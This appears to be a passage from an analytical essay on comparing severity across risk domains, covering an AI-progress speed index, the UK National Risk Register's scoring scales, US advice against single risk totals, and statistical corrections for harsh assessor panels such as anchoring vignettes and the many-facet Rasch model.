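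For AI that automates AI research, Anterola and colleagues measure the speed of AI progress rather than harm, using an index that combines many benchmarks. Faster progress could worsen every other risk, including loss of control, but they see no feasible way to model how. On Anthropic's version of the index, the company's best score rose from 145 to 161 in the 134 days before Mythos Preview, or 43.6 points a year. The earlier trend was 16.4 points a year, so progress was about 2.7 times as fast as before, below the threshold of five times.

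The threshold comes from two company policies. OpenAI's refers to progress at five times the 2024 speed for several months, and Anthropic's refers to progress at double the usual speed for a year. If "several" means three, both imply 12 months of extra progress, since (5 − 1) × 3 = (2 − 1) × 12. But the equivalence holds only at those two points. A company that tripled its speed for a year would gain 24 months of extra progress without ever crossing the common threshold. A limit on total extra progress would cover this case.

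The three measures may help compare companies, but they can't rank the domains, because nobody can say whether $67.9 billion a year is worse than progress at 2.7 times the usual speed.

### Britain's common scale

The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023) uses one scale to compare 89 risks as different as floods, terrorism, cyberattacks and pandemics. The department responsible for each risk describes a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst version that is still plausible, so that the register doesn't compare the best case of one risk with the worst case of another. The department then scores the scenario from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions: human welfare, behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations.

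The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* reproduces a fuller version of the scale from the 2020 register. The last column below is new and shows the price per life at which the highest death toll and the highest cost at each level would be equal.

| Level | Deaths | Economic cost | People evacuated over three days | People who feel more vulnerable | Implied price per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
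| 1 | 1–8 | Under £10 million | 50 | Fewer than tens of thousands | £1.25 million |
| 2 | 9–40 | £10–100 million | 200–1,000 | Tens of thousands | £2.5 million |
| 3 | 41–200 | £100 million–£1 billion | 5,000 | Hundreds of thousands | £5 million |
| 4 | 201–1,000 | £1–10 billion | 20,000 | Millions | £10 million |
| 5 | Over 1,000 | Over £10 billion | 100,000 | A significant share of the population | No upper limit |

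Deaths rise about fivefold from one level to the next and costs tenfold, so the implied price of a death roughly doubles with each level. The government doesn't present these figures as prices and may have chosen the bands for convenience, but a planner who treats a 4 for deaths as equal to a 4 for cost is accepting the implied price. The California law covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, which implies a different price, $20 million per death or serious injury.

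The top level has no upper limit, so scenarios with 1,100 deaths and 500,000 deaths both score 5. In the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), a pandemic that makes up to half the population ill shares a cell of the risk matrix with a failure of the drinking water supply. Both are rated catastrophic, with a 5–25% chance of happening within five years, so the matrix can't show which would be worse.

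The rule for combining the dimensions has changed too. In the 2015 edition of the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies*, the overall impact was the mean of five scores. By 2026, the most severe consequences determined it. Suppose one risk scores 5 for deaths and 0 on four other dimensions, while another scores 2 on all five. The second risk ranks higher by the mean (2 to 1), but the first ranks higher by the worst score (5 to 2). Choosing between these rules means deciding whether a harm concentrated in one dimension is worse than one spread across several.

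Like the composite in the Global Risk Index, the National Risk Register's overall score doesn't show the separate harms behind it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes a cyberattack on water infrastructure that the register rates "moderate", with up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds. The word "moderate" alone doesn't show whether the deaths or the costs matter more.

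The register's likelihood scores for attacks are not directly comparable with those for accidents and natural hazards. It assesses attacks over two years and the others over five, but uses the same percentage bands for both. An attack with a 2% chance each year has about a 4% chance over two years and scores 3. A storm with the same annual chance has nearly a 10% chance over five years and scores 4.

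The Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the 2019 version of the method for the UK government, after consulting more than 130 people and organisations that use it or contribute to it. It made 13 recommendations, many of which the government adopted. It also argued that decisions should depend less on likelihood and more on impact and preparedness, and proposed a matrix with those two axes. This matrix is useful for rare harms, because officials can check whether a country has enough vaccines or trained staff, but can hardly check the probability of an unprecedented attack. The government has nevertheless kept likelihood on its matrix, including in the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026). In a later comment on the public inquiry into Covid-19, the Academy said the inquiry had highlighted strategic flaws in how the country assessed its risks.

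The scale leaves out chronic risks, which do gradual damage over years. The UK government counts AI among these and assesses them by a separate method, though departments must still explain how AI could worsen sudden emergencies such as cyberattacks. Using a separate method seems wise, since a slow loss of human control would fit badly on a scale made for floods and explosions.

### American advice against a single total

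The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) opposed the kind of total that Britain uses. Congress had asked whether the department could combine all its risks, from hurricanes to terrorism, in one analysis. The council advised against trying, because terrorism and natural disasters "cannot be combined in one meaningful indicator of risk". It recommended comparative analysis instead, in which analysts study the risks side by side without converting them to a common measure.

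One reason was that engineers have long records of floods and can test their models against past disasters, but there are few major terrorist attacks to learn from. The National Research Council noted that, even in mature fields, estimates are often uncertain by a factor of three to ten or more. Each column of the British matrix covers roughly a factor of five, so an error of that size can easily move a risk into another column.

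The other reason was that attackers adapt. The department often calculated risk as threat × vulnerability × consequences. This can work for a flood, because a higher river wall doesn't change the rainfall. But guarding a building better may lead terrorists to choose another target, so reducing vulnerability in one place can raise the threat elsewhere. The same objection applies to any AI risk model that multiplies a fixed number of attacks by a chance of success.

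The National Research Council gave this advice in 2010 and tied it to the methods available at the time. Better statistics may have since weakened the first reason, but they can't put a value on dignity or stop attackers from adapting. Britain's approach is still defensible for broad planning, because officials can prepare for mass casualties or power cuts whatever the cause. But it is a poor guide to whether one catastrophic risk deserves more money than another.

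The National Research Council says analysts who add unlike harms together should also report the separate figures and explain any harm they leave out. A rubric should require the same, with the score for each harm shown beside any total.

### A harsh panel or a dangerous domain

Separate panels may use even a perfect severity scale differently. Suppose biologists score only biological cases and give them an average of 3.8 out of 5, while security experts score only cyber cases and give them an average of 2.9. The 0.9 gap could mean that biological misuse is worse, or that biologists give higher scores than security experts would to the same case.

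The scores can't show which explanation is right, because each average combines the danger of the domain with the harshness of the panel. Adding more biologists would not separate the two, nor would perfect agreement within each panel or a high pooled intraclass correlation. The same ambiguity arises when SaferAI divides scoring between two researchers and when the AI Safety Index assigns experts to particular domains.

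To separate the two, some people have to score cases in both domains. Suppose both panels score the same six biological cases and the same six cyber cases. The results depend on which exchange the organisation uses:

| Cases that both panels score | How much higher the biologists score them | Remaining lead of biology over cyber |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unknown | 0.9, uncorrected |
| Six biological cases | 0.2 | 0.7 |
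| Six cyber cases | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| Both sets | 0.6 on average | 0.3 |

In this example, each panel overrates cases from the field it knows less well by 0.4. This hides some of the biologists' harshness when the security experts rate the biological cases, and makes the biologists seem harsher than they are when they rate the cyber cases. An exchange in one direction would have given the wrong answer, and the organisation could not have noticed. Exchanging both sets cancels the effect, but only if both panels overreact equally to unfamiliar cases.

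The remaining lead of 0.3 is also uncertain. If the gap between panels varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each set, the 95% confidence interval for the corrected lead runs from about zero to 0.6. The interval leaves out uncertainty about whether the original cases represent their domains. Narrowing it to 0.15 either side would take about 46 shared cases.

A guide to Britain's risk assessment method, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), lists review groups for particular domains, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It also lists groups for human welfare, essential services, the economy and behaviour, which can examine one kind of impact across many risks. Economists who review the cost of both a flood and a cyberattack are more likely to notice if one department has used a stricter standard. They still need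 domain experts to describe what would happen in each scenario before they can judge it.

### Shared reference cases

Experts who can't judge cases outside their field can still score a common set of short, invented cases, called anchoring vignettes. The political scientist Gary King and colleagues developed the method for surveys in which people from different countries meant different things by the same answers. In one comparison, Chinese respondents reported more say in government than Mexican respondents did, but the order reversed once the researchers adjusted for how each group had rated the same fictional people.

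A risk panel could score three vignettes from outside all its members' specialisms: a train crash with 30 deaths, a week-long regional power cut and a dam failure with 800 deaths. Suppose a biologist scores them 2, 4 and 5, then gives a pathogen case a 4. A security expert scores them 1, 2 and 4, then gives a network attack a 3. The network attack is worse on this common standard, despite its lower score, because the security expert placed it between the power cut and the dam failure, while the biologist rated the pathogen case level with the power cut.

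The method relies on all assessors understanding each vignette the same way. A security expert who knows how a power cut disrupts water and telephone services may see more harm in a vignette about one than a biologist does. The method also relies on assessors applying the same standard to vignettes as to real cases, but they may be more careful when a real company's reputation is at stake. Vignettes should therefore spell out the consequences and look as much like real cases as possible. If an assessor gives two vignettes the same score, the organisation loses some of the detail it needs for the correction.

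### The many-facet Rasch model

With more data, analysts can estimate every assessor's harshness at once. The many-facet Rasch model builds on work by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, which Mike Linacre extended to panels of raters in the 1980s. It predicts the odds that an assessor will choose one level over the level below:

ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = B − D − C − F_k

P_k is the probability of a score at level k, and ln is the natural logarithm. B is the danger of the case, D is how hard it is to get a high score on the question, and C is the assessor's reluctance to give high scores. F_k is the extra difficulty of moving up to level k from the level below.

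Suppose a case has B = 1, and D and F_k are zero. An assessor with C = 0 will choose the higher level over the lower one 73% of the time, because the odds are e^1, or about 2.7 to 1. A more reluctant assessor, with C = 1, is equally likely to choose either. The model estimates these values from all the scores, then calculates each case's danger as if all the assessors had been equally harsh.

A statistical model can't separate the danger of the cases from the assessors' reluctance to give high ratings if the panels have no cases or assessors in common. Adding 1 to the danger of every biological case and 1 to the reluctance of every biologist leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the data fit both versions equally well. An analyst can get a single answer by assuming that the two panels are equally reluctant on average, but that assumes away the difference the model is supposed to estimate.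 The assessors need to be linked by shared cases, either directly or through other assessors. Vignettes rated by more than one panel can provide these links.

The model also assumes that an assessor is equally harsh on every case. It can't correct for a biologist who is stricter about laboratory accidents than about deliberate attacks, although large differences between predicted and actual scores will help identify them. It also places all cases on a single scale from less to more dangerous. If scores are based on deaths in one domain and dignity in the other, the software will still rank the cases together, without any evidence that the two belong on the same scale.

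### Testing whether a level means the same

An analyst can check whether domains share a scale by letting F_k take a separate value in each. Suppose the step from "partial" to "clear" evidence has a difficulty of 0.4 in cyber and 1.5 in biology. The difference is 1.1, with a standard error of 0.4 and a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 1.9. For equally well-evidenced cases and the same assessor, the odds of "clear" over "partial" are a third as high in biology as in cyber. "Clear" means different things in the two domains, so the organisation should revise the anchors before comparing the domains.

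This test is limited because an analyst can tell that two cases from different domains are equally well evidenced only if some questions or shared cases mean the same in both domains. Someone has to justify the choice of those questions or cases by argument, because the model can't test every item at once.

The organisation can run a simpler test without a model. It draws 40 pairs of cases that all scored 3 for severity, each pair with one biological and one cyber case. It describes only their consequences and asks assessors from both fields to pick the worse case in each pair. If a 3 means the same in both domains, they should pick the biological case about half the time, and any count from 14 to 26 could easily be chance. If they pick it 32 times, biological cases are getting the same score as less severe cyber cases.

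### When to stop ranking domains

An organisation should stop ranking its domains against each other if no assessor or reference case links the panels, or if a level still fails these tests after getting new anchors. It should also stop if different reasonable prices for a life or for lost dignity change the order. When a domain has no usable estimate, as Anterola and colleagues found for biological misuse, leaving it out of the ranking is better than placing it last.

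The organisation can still rank cases within each domain and compare ways of reducing risk. The National Research Council was more optimistic about a common analysis for this purpose, because the same measure may reduce several risks. Suppose a government can spend £10 million either on checking who buys access to powerful AI models or on training hospital staff for emergencies. If the checks would prevent more deaths, more financial loss and more intimate-image abuse, they are the better choice however the government weighs lives, money and dignity. If the training would save more lives but the checks would prevent more abuse, the responsible minister has to choose and should publish the reason.
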